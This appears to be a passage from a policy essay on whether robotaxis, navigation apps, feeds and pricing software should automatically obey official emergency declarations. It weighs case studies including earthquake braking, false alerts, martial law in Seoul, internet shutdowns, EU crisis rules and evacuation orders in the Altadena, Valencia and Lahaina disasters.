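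BART's automatic braking has few documented benefits. BART's main example of a success is the magnitude 6.0 Napa earthquake of 2014, when the system activated as designed at 3:20 a.m., but no trains were running. The drawbacks are easier to see. Hoodline's *East Bay Quake Jolts Commute as BART Slows Systemwide* (2026) reported delays of up to 20 minutes after an earthquake of about magnitude 4.2 on 2 February 2026, with no reported damage. BART ran trains slowly while staff inspected the tracks, so much of the delay came from these precautions rather than from the few seconds of automatic braking.

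Phones and trains respond to different levels of shaking. After an earthquake in Mendocino County in June 2026, people in Oakland and Berkeley received phone alerts but felt little. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explained that these alerts go out even when the system expects only "weak" shaking. BART waits for stronger shaking before it slows a train. This difference fits the decision rule well, since getting under a table for no reason disrupts a person much less than an unnecessary slowdown disrupts a railway full of passengers.

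### Two false alarms

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. Reuters reported, in a story carried by Aletihad, that phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received instructions to drop, cover and hold on. A USGS geophysicist said the system had overstated earthquakes before, but this was probably its first report of one that didn't occur. Berkeley's seismologists said the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019, according to Briefly's *Earthquake alert that startled Oakland this morning was a false alarm* (2025).

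One false alert in about 171 would put *p* above 0.99. But an alert counts as "real" here if there was an earthquake, and many of those earthquakes would not have damaged a railway, so the chance that a given alert justifies braking is much lower. BART can accept those odds because an unnecessary slowdown does little harm. A city might not be able to accept them for closing its only bridge. It isn't clear whether any trains slowed in December, since the USGS account mentions only phone channels.

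Automatically checking an order against several sources gives little protection if the sources share a fault. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) found that five seismometers had contributed false data. Three did so because of faulty communications with Reno, one was itself faulty, and one picked up local noise in a city. The three affected by the Reno fault could not independently confirm one another. Similarly, an evacuation zone that appears in Waze, in Google Maps and on a highway sign may come from one officer's mistaken map, in which case a robotaxi could not detect the mistake by comparing the three.

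Japan had a larger false alarm on 16 October 2026. Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026) reported that the Japan Meteorological Agency's automated system mistook a magnitude 6.9 earthquake near Kamchatka, Russia, for a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands. The agency warned a large part of the country, from Hokkaido to the region west of Tokyo, and forecast shaking as strong as 7, the top of Japan's scale. The strongest shaking recorded in Japan was 1. Investigators found that the software had applied a formula meant for domestic earthquakes to a distant one, and had used one location to calculate the magnitude and another to forecast the shaking.

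In response to the warning, the railway operator's earthquake protection system cut power to the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line west from Tokyo, between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi. Nobody at the railway had to approve this. The agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, the first time it had retracted a public earthquake warning, and trains started again at 12:55 p.m., 15 minutes after the warning. A stoppage of that length is worth accepting if the same system slows trains before a real disaster.

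A simple check might have caught this mistake, because instruments have never recorded an earthquake above magnitude 9.5. But software that paused on any unprecedented reading would also pause during an unprecedented earthquake, when a delay would do the most harm. In 2016 noise at a single seismometer produced a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay, which the agency cancelled after 15 seconds. Waiting for a second sensor would probably have prevented that forecast, but it would also shorten the warning for people close to a real earthquake.

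The withdrawal in October also caused some confusion, because some phones played the same chime for it as for the warning. Software can avoid this if it reads the message type, but the confusion shows why it is worth testing the cancellation as carefully as the alert.

Automatic obedience is unusually easy to justify for trains in an earthquake, because there is almost no time to consult anyone and the trains can restart within minutes. An evacuation order usually leaves more time, depends on an official's judgement and affects people with very different needs. The success of automatic braking is therefore good evidence for closing a street to robotaxis during a gas leak, but it does little to support letting an AI agent rearrange a family's evacuation.

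### What broadcasters must relay

Federal rules have long required American radio and television stations to transmit some alerts while letting them choose whether to transmit others. As of July 2026, *§ 11.51 EAS code and Attention Signal Transmission requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, required stations to transmit national emergency messages and nationwide tests immediately. It gave them up to an hour to transmit the required monthly test.

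Stations have much more freedom with state and local emergencies such as tornadoes, floods and toxic leaks. eCFR's *§ 11.55 EAS operation during a State or Local Area emergency* lets them activate the system "at their discretion". Under eCFR's *§ 11.52 EAS code and Attention Signal Monitoring requirements*, each station's management chooses which types of local alert will interrupt its programmes automatically. For example, a station can relay tornado warnings automatically and have staff decide whether to relay snow warnings.

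The station makes these choices before the emergency, so its equipment doesn't have to estimate probabilities when the alert arrives. Stations may also delay an automatic interruption by up to 15 minutes, except for national messages and nationwide tests. That is enough time for a person to check a flood watch, but it could use up all the warning time for a tornado.

Stations without staff on duty must interrupt their programmes automatically, and the equipment must keep a permanent record of each alert's sender, type, area and valid time. Staff who control a station remotely may override an automatic alert. The middle position would require something similar of an empty robotaxi, which also has nobody present to decide whether to obey.

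The rules also require a brief automated check. When a state or local alert arrives in the older broadcast format and the station hasn't already found a matching CAP version, the station must wait at least ten seconds and then look for one on IPAWS. If it finds one, it transmits that version instead. This shows that a system can consult a second channel with little delay, though the check doesn't establish whether the alert is true.

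The weakest part of this case is the requirement to know the sender. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to require strong passwords, prompt security updates and firewalls on stations' alerting equipment. Winslow (2026) reported in *FCC Adopts New Cybersecurity Requirements for Alerting Systems* that a rule requiring authentication of every alert before transmission was still only a proposal. The FCC therefore requires stations to relay national messages immediately but does not yet require them to authenticate every alert.

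Broadcasters and BART also rehearse. Stations run weekly and monthly tests, and federal officials scheduled a nationwide one for November 2026, the first since 2023 (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide Emergency Alert System Test Set for November*). BART triggers its earthquake system every quarter while passengers are on board. Rehearsal should be one of the conditions for automatic obedience, because without it an operator may learn only during a fire that its fleet can't leave a district.

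| Condition | BART's earthquake braking | Broadcasters' alert relay | California's geofencing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sender | Direct link to ShakeAlert | Assigned sources and IPAWS, with authentication of every alert only proposed | No required check |
| Defined area | BART estimates the shaking itself | State and county codes | Address, intersection, coordinates or similar |
| Expiry | Staff decide after a hold of at least five minutes | Valid time period in the alert | Initial duration, which an official can extend |
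| Easy to undo | Yes, trains speed up again | Programmes resume, but people may already have acted | Usually, unless a car has left someone behind |
| Human override | Drivers and the control centre | Station staff, except for national messages | No power for the company to refuse |
| Log | BART's public account doesn't mention one | Compulsory | Quarterly reports from July 2028 |

When a station relays a false alert, it interrupts a programme, but listeners can still look outside before they act. A robotaxi that obeys the same alert may have driven away from them before they can check. The broadcasters' rules are therefore a better model for who should choose the automatic responses than for how much a machine should do automatically. Broadcasters choose most of their automatic responses in advance, and BART chose how much shaking should slow its trains. California's robotaxi companies have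 no such choice once a geofencing message arrives. Before the next fire season, a county and its robotaxi companies could agree on which orders the cars will obey at once and which a dispatcher must confirm first.

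## The case against tying machines to declared emergencies

Because a county and a robotaxi company both want people out of a fire, they can agree in advance on which fire orders the cars will obey. Civil-liberties groups worry about emergencies in which the government and the public want different things. A president may declare an emergency for political advantage or without legal grounds, or keep it in force long after the danger has passed. Egypt's state of emergency ran from April 2017 to October 2021, according to the Library of Congress (2024).

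These groups have a particular reason to worry about software. An emergency decree has little effect until soldiers, police officers, engineers and editors carry it out, and some of them hesitate or ask to see the order in writing. That delay gives judges time to hear a case, legislators time to vote and people time to gather in the street. A machine that obeys at once removes the delay. Even a few hours can matter, as in South Korea in December 2024, when the legislature voted to end martial law the same night it was declared.

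### Martial law in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol announced martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December. The decree, *Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo* (2024), took effect at 11 p.m. It banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, prohibited "fake news" and put all media under military control. It also ordered striking doctors back to work within 48 hours.

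South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly, 151 of its 300 members, demands it. Won, in *A Nightmare of Emergency Martial Law in South Korea*, describes this power as a safeguard in the 1987 constitution. After President Yoon declared martial law, the police chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Some members climbed over the wall and others never got in. At about 1 a.m., the 190 who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it at about 4:30. If the blockade had kept out 40 more members, the motion would have failed by one vote.

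The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the verdict, the court attributed the National Assembly's quick vote to demand an end to martial law to citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police". Yoon had told commanders to break down the doors and drag the Assembly members out, but the soldiers didn't manage it.

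Software built to obey the decree would have actively enforced it. A feed could have hidden posts as "fake news" for calling people to the Assembly, and a robotaxi could have obeyed the blockade and refused to take a member there. This is speculative, since no such systems were in place, but with a margin of 40 votes, it wouldn't have taken many refused rides to change the result. Software that waited for the president to cancel the decree would also have kept enforcing it for three and a half hours after the vote.

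Checking the sender wouldn't have helped, because the order came from South Korea's president. A program might have caught some of the procedural faults that the court found, such as the missing signatures of the prime minister and other ministers, but the main fault was that there was no crisis. Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the court required an actual crisis beyond what the police could manage, not just the president's belief that there was one. A program would have had seconds to make a decision that took eight judges about four months.

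### Internet shutdowns

Telecoms companies already receive emergency orders to shut off service, and they often comply. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Of these, 125 happened during armed conflict and 64 during protests or political instability. Governments that acknowledged the protest shutdowns usually said they were protecting national security or public safety.

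Many shutdowns outlast the events that prompted them, and 75 of the shutdowns recorded in 2025 continued into 2026. After protests began in Togo in June 2025, the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, YouTube and other services, some for as long as three months. They also slowed the whole internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day until early September.

A shutdown can put people in danger by cutting off warnings. An aid worker said that residents of Tamu, a township in Myanmar, took shelter whenever their phones lost signal, because they had learned that an airstrike often followed.

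The count comes from a campaign against shutdowns, and it includes blocks on single apps as well as blackouts. Governments acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns, so in most cases there was no public declaration for software to read, and the count isn't quite evidence about declared emergencies. The figures do show that officials often give companies such orders privately. A rule that machines may act only on published orders would therefore exclude many of the worst orders, though not Yoon's decree.

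A French case shows how slowly courts can respond. In May 2024, during riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, the prime minister blocked TikTok there for about two weeks. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled the block unlawful in April 2025, more than ten months after it had ended. The court said a government could block a platform in exceptional circumstances, but only temporarily and while it put less drastic measures in place.

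After looting in several French cities on 17 October 2026, former prime minister Gabriel Attal called for a "targeted temporary" block on social networks, as RTL's *Couper les réseaux sociaux pour empêcher les violences* (2026) reported. But a formal state of emergency would have given the government only limited powers, because the 1955 law behind it mainly allows measures against individuals, as Boero (2026) explained in *Après les violents pillages, pourquoi l’état d’urgence ne permettrait pas de bloquer*. On 20 October the digital minister questioned the platforms about calls to violence but planned no block, according to Rees's *Violences urbaines* (2026).

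Six days later, RTL's *Manifestations du 24 octobre* (2026) relayed a claim by the news site Blast that the government had asked the four main telecoms operators to suspend access to social networks for the protests on 24 October. Users had reported faults that weekend, but these could have had other causes. If the claim is true, the outcome depended on whether someone at each operator questioned the request's legal basis, which a system built to comply automatically would not have done.

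### Showing official information and hiding other posts

Recommender feeds give each post a score, mostly by predicting whether a user will react to it, and show the highest-scoring posts first. In an emergency, a company can pin the official order at the top of the feed or lower the scores of posts that contradict it. These two measures have very different risks, though people often discuss them together as "promoting reliable information".

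A pinned order takes up one place, and everyone can see it. If the order is wrong, users can say so in the next post. Pinning Yoon's decree might even have helped the resistance, because people would have learned sooner what he had banned.

Demotion is harder to notice, because neither the writer nor the readers can see that a post has dropped from third place to three-hundredth. It also requires software to identify false posts. Suppose people write 10,000 posts about the Alder County fire and 100 of them contain dangerous falsehoods. A very good classifier catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, which is 198 posts. About two-thirds of the demoted posts would be legitimate. One might be a report that the fire has already crossed the road the sheriff told people to use, which may be the most useful post in the feed even though it contradicts the order.

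The argument for demotion is that feeds already favor whatever tends to get a reaction, which can include a call to burn down a town hall. Puel (2026), in *Le front digital des émeutes en France*, argues that no democracy can survive unless it takes control of the platforms, which he calls critical infrastructure. This is a good reason to regulate feeds, but it doesn't explain why the rules should depend on an emergency declaration. Inciting violence is always illegal in France, and platforms can remove such posts under ordinary law, though they may lack the staff to do it quickly during a riot.

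Still, ordinary law can become harsher after a crisis. A Senate amendment proposed later that October would have sped up the removal of posts calling for violence. RTL's *Une pratique de régime autoritaire* ("A practice of an authoritarian regime", 2026) took its title from criticism of the amendment.

During a fire, a company could also show the newest local posts first instead of ranking them by predicted reactions. That would treat the sheriff's supporters and critics alike and reduce the chance that someone follows a road report from six hours ago. But it would give more space to people who post constantly, including spammers, so it would work best alongside a pinned order.

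### The European Union's crisis rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has two articles on what platforms should do in a crisis. Both involve the European Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators.

| | Article 36: crisis response | Article 48: crisis protocols |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it | Extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health |
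| Who acts | The Commission, if the Board recommends it | The Commission and the platforms, if the Board recommends drawing up a protocol |
| Services covered | Very large platforms and search engines, which reach about 10 percent of the EU's population each month | The same, and smaller platforms where appropriate |
| Binding | Yes | No |
| What platforms do | Assess whether they contribute to the threat, take proportionate measures against it, and report back | Display official crisis information prominently, name a contact for the crisis, or assign more staff |
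| Duration | Up to three months, with an extension of up to three more | As short as necessary, under a procedure set out in the protocol |

A national declaration of emergency doesn't trigger either article, and a wildfire in one district would be too small for Article 36. Even in a continent-wide crisis, nothing happens automatically. The Board has to recommend action, the Commission has to decide on it, and the platform then chooses its own measures. Those can include changing its recommender system, so Article 36 allows platforms to demote content as well as pin it. The Commission must publish its decision and show that the action is strictly necessary. It can also ask a platform to reconsider measures that are ineffective or go too far.

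The Commission wanted a crisis response mechanism because a platform could follow all the normal rules and still be unprepared for something extraordinary, European Business Review reported. Rights groups objected when it proposed the mechanism late in the negotiations, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. EDRi's *Public Statement on New Crisis Response Mechanism* (2022) called the measures overly broad and criticised the closed-door talks. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned of "far-reaching restrictions on freedom of expression" for millions of people.

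The time limit, the Board's role and the duty to publish address part of this criticism. But no court or parliament has to approve a decision beforehand, and a platform that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. A company that isn't sure what the Commission wants may therefore hide more than it needs to. The platform's freedom to choose its measures protects it from a direct order to remove particular posts, but also makes it harder to tell who is responsible when legitimate posts disappear.

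The Commission doesn't appear to have used Article 36 by late November 2026. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), a running summary of the law updated in October, lists the duty but no decision under it. During the French unrest, the Commission urged platforms to deal with the amplification of calls for violence but announced no formal proceeding, according to EconoTimes' *EU Defends Peaceful Protest in France, Urges Platforms to Curb Incitement* (2026). The Commission has been restrained so far, but nobody knows how it would act in a war or a pandemic.

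The voluntary measures may expand first. In November 2025 the Commission announced a protocol for incidents as well as crises, and Jahangir (2025) gives election interference and cross-border disinformation campaigns as examples. These happen much more often than pandemics, so a tool meant for extraordinary circumstances could become fairly routine. The European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2026) shows that the Board was still discussing the protocol a year later. The rules also now cover more than social media, because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026.

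### Price caps that start with a declaration

Price caps are the best counterexample to the civil-liberties position. Under section 396 of California's Penal Code, once the President, the governor or a local authority declares an emergency, sellers may not raise prices by more than 10 percent on many essentials, including food, fuel, building materials, hotel rooms and rented homes. The cap usually lasts 30 days, or 180 days for repairs and rebuilding, and officials can extend it. A seller can exceed it only by proving that its costs rose.

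Governor Gavin Newsom declared an emergency on 7 January 2025, as fires spread through Pacific Palisades and Altadena. This limited the rent on a house that had been listed at $4,000 a month to $4,400. Many landlords ignored the limit, and volunteers collected more than a thousand suspicious listings in a public spreadsheet. State prosecutors charged an estate agent after a couple who had lost their home applied for a house and learned that the rent had risen 38 percent. In July, Los Angeles sued Airbnb, alleging illegal increases at 2,000 or more properties.

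Software probably caused some of these increases without anyone intending to profit from the fires, because pricing programs raise prices when demand rises. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, told companies to adjust their algorithms or stop using them. The adjustment is simple if the program has the old price *P*, because it only has to charge the lower of its own recommendation and 1.1 × *P*. This hard constraint starts with a declaration, and few people would call it a threat to liberty.

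Some cases are harder to program. A home that was not on the rental market in the previous year has no recent rent to base a cap on, so the law limits its rent to 160 percent of a federal estimate of fair rent. The software also can't look up the cap's boundary on a map, because Bonta's office reads the law as applying anywhere in California where the emergency increases demand, which could include a hotel two counties away.

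Ride-hailing fares have no single "earlier price" because they change by the minute. Uber agreed to a different formula with New York's attorney general in 2014. During an emergency, it may charge no more than its highest price from the previous 60 days, excluding the three days with the highest prices. If the four most expensive days had peaks of 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.8 times the normal fare, the cap is 2.8. Uber said it would adopt the same policy across the United States.

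A price cap can also do harm. High fares bring out more drivers, so an evacuation with capped fares may have fewer cars, and a rent cap doesn't add any homes. Declarations can come too late as well. When a gunman took hostages in a Sydney café in December 2014, Uber's fares rose automatically as people tried to leave the city centre, before any declaration could have stopped them. Uber later refunded the riders.

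Price caps are acceptable partly because a landlord who loses rent under a declaration that a court later finds unlawful can be repaid fairly easily. The legislature also wrote the rule years before the fire, so the governor chose when it would start and how long to extend it, but not what it required. In Seoul, the government issued the declaration and the rules on the same evening.

Canada used its Emergencies Act for the first time in February 2022, against blockades by opponents of pandemic restrictions. The cabinet then wrote rules requiring banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order, and banks froze more than 200. A federal judge ruled in January 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably. Computers could carry out an account freeze as easily as a rent cap, but here the cabinet that declared the emergency also decided what the computers had to do, and to whom.

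### Curfews and closures around protests

Supporters of automatic obedience can reply that they want robotaxis to stay out of burning streets, not machines to enforce martial law. Civil libertarians can accept this if they distinguish narrow orders about a place from broad grants of power. An order to avoid four blocks for an hour specifies exactly what a machine must do, but a declaration that gives a president control of the media specifies almost nothing, so no machine should act on it directly.

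The distinction works well for fires, gas leaks and floods, but is harder to apply to curfews. On 19 October 2026 the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, told prefects, who represent the state in each region, to impose partial curfews where there had been violence. Like a road closure, a curfew covers a set area and set hours, but it forbids people from being outside at all. It usually has exceptions, such as for night workers and people who need a doctor.

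Suppose a robotaxi company gets 1,000 requests during a curfew, and 300 come from people who are allowed to travel. Refusing every request would strand those 300, perhaps including a nurse on the way to a shift. The company could instead show passengers the rule, ask them to confirm that they have a permitted reason to travel, and leave the police to check. Some people would lie, as some do to police officers now. But the police would still have to enforce the curfew themselves, and they could use their judgement about whom to stop.

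The blockade in Seoul is an even harder case. A machine would have received it as a small polygon around one building with an instruction to keep out, just like an order for a gas leak. An order covering a small area can therefore serve a broad abuse of power, and a machine can't detect that from the size of the polygon. A police officer in California might use a geofence to keep robotaxis away from a sudden protest by calling the protest a danger to life or property.

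Companies could reduce this risk by having their systems obey automatically only when an order names a physical hazard, but an official can falsely report a gas leak. A better safeguard is to make an exception for trips to parliaments, courts and polling stations. The car could take its passengers to the edge of the closed area, tell them about the order and let them walk. If the hazard is real, officers at the cordon can turn them back. That would have been enough in Seoul, because the members who got in over the wall were on foot.

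## How often official orders come late or are wrong

Most bad orders probably come from officials doing their best with too little time or information, though an official could also fake a gas leak to break up a protest. If an order comes late, automatic obedience is no help until the order arrives, but it does little harm unless a machine treats the lack of an order as a sign that an area is safe. If an order is wrong, obeying it makes things worse, and the more machines obey, the more people the mistake affects.

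### How long an order takes to reach a car

Six things have to happen before a navigation app acts on an evacuation order. Someone detects the danger, a commander decides which areas to evacuate, and staff draft the message and publish it. The app company's servers then receive it, and the app works out new routes.

Suppose a fire is 1 mile from a road and moving toward it at 2 miles an hour, so it will arrive in 30 minutes. If detecting the fire takes 10 minutes, deciding to issue an order 10, drafting it 15, publishing it 5, loading it into a navigation app 4 and rerouting drivers 1, the app changes its routes after 45 minutes, which is 15 minutes after the fire reaches the road. The app company controls only the last 5 of those 45 minutes. Even if it cut them to zero, the routes would change 10 minutes too late.

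Better software at the county can save more time. During the January 2025 fires in Los Angeles County, commanders in the field told a county emergency official at their command post which areas to evacuate. That official phoned or texted a colleague in the emergency operations centre, who entered the areas into the alert system. This relay took 20 to 30 minutes, down from 30 to 60 under the county's previous system, according to the Associated Press's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025).

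Much of the improvement may have come from drawing the evacuation zones in advance. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that staff used to draw each area by hand and move files between several systems, which was slow and caused errors. Now a firefighter can radio in the name of a zone. Letting a commander select the zone on a tablet and send it straight to the alert desk would save more time, but would also remove a person who might notice a mistake.

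Officials can also make up for a slow process by ordering people out earlier. If the process takes 45 minutes and residents need another 15 to drive out, someone has to spot a fire moving at 2 miles an hour while it is still 2 miles away. But a fire that far off may turn before it reaches the town. Suppose 3 in 10 fires reach the town from 2 miles away, and 6 in 10 from 1 mile away. Acting at 2 miles gives everyone time to leave, but 7 in 10 orders are unnecessary, compared with 4 in 10 at 1 mile. A county can therefore reduce its late orders by accepting more unnecessary ones, and software that obeys both kinds will act late or unnecessarily as often as the county does.

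### West Altadena in the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire started on the evening of 7 January 2025 near Altadena, north of Pasadena. It killed 19 civilians and destroyed 9,419 structures, according to Cal Fire's *Incident Update Eaton Fire* (2026). LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials* reported that all but one of the deaths were west of Lake Avenue, which divides Altadena. Neighbourhoods to the east received orders and warnings during the evening, but the first alert for the west went out at 3:25 a.m. on 8 January.

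Los Angeles County hired a consulting firm, McChrystal Group, to review its alerts. The times below come mainly from the extracts of that review the county published. The delivery times come from Genasys, which supplied the alert software, as reported in Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says*.

| Step | What happened in west Altadena | Could an app company have shortened it? |
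|---|---|---|
| Detection | First confirmed building fire at 12:55 a.m.; a crew radioed at 2:18 that the front seemed to be moving west | No |
| Decision | Commanders began assessing more areas after the 2:18 call and gave the instruction at about 3:00 | No |
| Drafting | Staff relayed the instruction and sent the alert at 3:25 | No |
| Publication | Across the county's alerts, 5½ minutes on average to reach phones, and 14 at most | Slightly, by reading the alert from a server |
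| Ingestion and rerouting | No published figures | Yes |

About two and a half hours passed between the first confirmed building fire and the alert. The commanders' decision took roughly 42 minutes of that, and the relay took 25. An app that reacted instantly to the alert would have helped people who were already driving at 3:25, but it couldn't have warned anybody to leave at 1 a.m.

Whether the alert was late depends on what counts as the fire's arrival. The main front crossed Lake Avenue at about 5:13 a.m., according to Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), so the order came an hour and 48 minutes before the front. The department concludes that commanders did not delay the order. But wind-blown embers had been starting fires ahead of the front, and the order would have come too late for someone whose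 house caught fire at 1 a.m. The Associated Press found that orders for some Altadena neighbourhoods came long after houses had burned, and that there were similar delays in the Palisades fire.

Investigators also changed their account of what commanders knew. When the county review came out in September 2025, PBS SoCal highlighted an "hours-long delay", because firefighters recalled suggesting on a call just before midnight that the foothills be evacuated as far west as La Cañada. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), a correction issued in May 2026, weakened this evidence. Text messages sent minutes after the call named two zones that were already under orders, and mentioned neither Altadena nor La Cañada. The fire department says those zones were in Sierra Madre, to the east. The texts don't prove that nobody raised Altadena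 on the call, but the claim that commanders ignored a clear warning for three hours is now supported only by people's memories.

The fire department had commissioned Citygate Associates to investigate its decisions, and that investigation revealed the texts. Zaire Calvin, whose sister died in the fire, told LAist that the report felt like another "slap in the face". Citygate blamed the conditions more than the commanders. High winds had grounded all aircraft at 6:45 p.m., about half an hour after they began flying, so commanders couldn't follow the fire from above. The county's rules were also unclear and contradictory about who could order an evacuation, according to the summary of the review by Los Angeles County (2025).

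An app that obeyed every official order would have treated west Altadena as outside the evacuation zone until 3:25 a.m., and might have sent people there. LAist reports that planners had used Lake Avenue as a zone boundary because it was a long, natural dividing line. Embers can blow across a street, so a robotaxi told to take its passengers just outside the evacuation zone could have left them in danger on the western side. Fleet operators could reduce this risk by treating a strip around every active zone as possibly unsafe and taking people well beyond it.

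Unofficial information failed too. The phrase "The fire is moving east" spread on social media and made some residents west of Lake Avenue less willing to leave. Some people received no alert, possibly because power shutoffs had disabled mobile towers or smoke had weakened the signal. If so, a navigation app on the same phone would also have lost its connection.

### The phone alert in Valencia

Detection was much less of a problem in the floods in Valencia, Spain, on 29 October 2024. The national weather agency issued its highest warning for heavy rain at about 7:30 that morning. The regional government, which was responsible for ordering protective action, didn't send an alert to phones until 8:11 p.m. By then water had filled streets and garages in the towns south of the city, and many people had drowned. More than 220 people died in the province.

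The text was also poor advice by that hour. It told people to avoid travelling in the province, but it didn't tell them to go upstairs or stay out of garages and basements, where many of the victims died. The judge investigating the deaths has called the alert late and wrong in its content. A robotaxi that interpreted "avoid travelling" as an instruction to stop where it was could have left its passengers in the path of the water.

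Spain's weather agency publishes its warnings in CAP format, so a routing app could have started avoiding low-lying roads in the morning, more than 12 hours before the phone alert. The University of Valencia similarly cancelled classes because of the forecast. An app that acted only on orders from the regional government would have waited for the phone alert. But a weather warning covers a large area and doesn't identify which streets will flood, so it makes more sense for the app to apply a soft penalty to roads beside ravines than to rule out driving.

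### The roadblocks in Lahaina

Obeying instructions could have been dangerous during the fire in Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, on 8 August 2023. *In deadly Maui fires, many had no warning and no way out*, by Boone, Hollingsworth and colleagues for the Associated Press, reconstructs that afternoon from interviews, videos, satellite images and public records.

Firefighters declared a brush fire contained at 9:55 a.m., but a resident saw it flare up again at about 2 p.m. At about 3:30, the electricity company reported more than 30 poles down in West Maui, including some along the highway at the southern end of town. Around the same time, the fire department closed the bypass road because of the fire. Together, the highway and bypass closures blocked the only way out to the south.

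Nate Baird and Courtney Stapleton left with their two sons after the boys smelled smoke at 3:40. When they turned south, they met cones and a crew working on the poles, who waved cars back towards town. They drove round the cones and reached the next town by 4:18. Kim Cuevas-Reyes ignored an instruction to turn right on Front Street, drove past the queue in the wrong lane and escaped with two children. The county announced at 5:20 that the road south was open. Survivors say some people on Front Street had died by then.

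Maui's police chief, John Pelletier, said officers never stopped people from leaving Lahaina but tried to keep them from driving over live power lines. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Baird family's account, because the people who waved them back were repairing poles and may not have been police. Hawaiian Electric later said its lines in West Maui had been without power for more than six hours when the afternoon fire began. If so, crews and drivers were avoiding wires that could no longer electrocute anyone, though fallen poles can still block a road.

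The closures probably don't explain most of the deaths. ABC News' *Hawaii wildfire victims made it just blocks before becoming trapped by flames* (2024) reports the findings of an investigation that the state's attorney general commissioned from the Fire Safety Research Institute. More than 60 percent of the 102 people who died had tried to flee. Searchers found them an average of only 800 feet from home, so many of them never got near the southern exit. More than two dozen died on or near Kuhua Street, a narrow road where a car accident trapped ten people. Downed poles, crashes, dead traffic signals and poor visibility caused jams, and locked gates blocked some back roads. Turning cars back from the south could have made those jams longer, but the findings don't show by how much.

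A hard constraint on the southern road would have removed it from every route for up to 1 hour and 50 minutes. The Baird family would have received directions back into town, and a robotaxi would have driven them there. On an ordinary day this would be sensible, because avoiding downed lines only takes extra time, but in Lahaina the alternative was also deadly. Suppose driving past the poles carried a 1 in 200 chance of death and waiting in the jam carried a 1 in 20 chance. By normal standards both roads should be closed, but a driver who has to choose should drive past the poles, which is ten times safer. A program that deletes closed roads can't make this comparison.

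A program could offer a closed road only when it finds no other safe way out, and state why the road was closed. It would need information on whether the road is on fire, covered in wires or physically impassable, and on obstacles that no official has published, such as Lahaina's locked gates.

### Alerts that reached the wrong people

On 9 January 2025, while the Eaton and Palisades fires were still burning, Los Angeles County prepared an evacuation warning for people near the smaller Kenneth fire. At 3:56 p.m. the warning went to the whole county instead, reaching nearly 10 million people.

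Staff had marked the right area, but the polygon didn't upload to IPAWS, which Genasys attributed to a network disruption. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) explained that Genasys's software didn't tell staff the polygon was missing. The IPAWS check on territory couldn't catch the mistake because Los Angeles County is allowed to alert the whole county. Genasys could not reproduce the error, but it added a prompt that warns staff when a message is about to go county-wide.

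The county cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. A robotaxi company that automatically obeyed both evacuation warnings and cancellations would have suspended trips for about three minutes. If it ignored cancellations and waited for new instructions, it would have suspended them for about 20. Either suspension would have been less tolerable that week than on an ordinary day, because some passengers would have been leaving real evacuation zones. A simple safeguard would be to ask a person before acting on any evacuation message that covers a whole county, since officials almost never intend to evacuate an entire county.

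Phones also kept receiving old alerts for days, even though the systems showed no active messages. The county first blamed mobile towers that were coming back online after losing power, but Garcia's report attributed the repeats to overloaded networks, long alert durations and messages without unique identifiers. Software that reads the full CAP file can compare identifiers and discard alerts it has already handled. A car that relies on the short phone broadcast can't always do this, and might turn round because of an order issued days earlier.

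At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a state employee mistakenly sent an alert to phones across Hawaii, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and telling people to take shelter. The Federal Communications Commission found that the state's emergency agency had been running a drill, which the employee took for a real attack. The drill recording began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill". The alert software's confirmation prompt didn't make clear that the message was real, and the employee clicked yes.

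The agency cancelled the alert within about five minutes, but this only stopped it from reaching phones that hadn't already received it. The agency had no prepared message for a false alarm, so people waited 38 minutes to learn that they were safe. Software designed to check for cancellations and pass them on could have told its users about half an hour earlier.

### Open roads that Google Maps showed as closed

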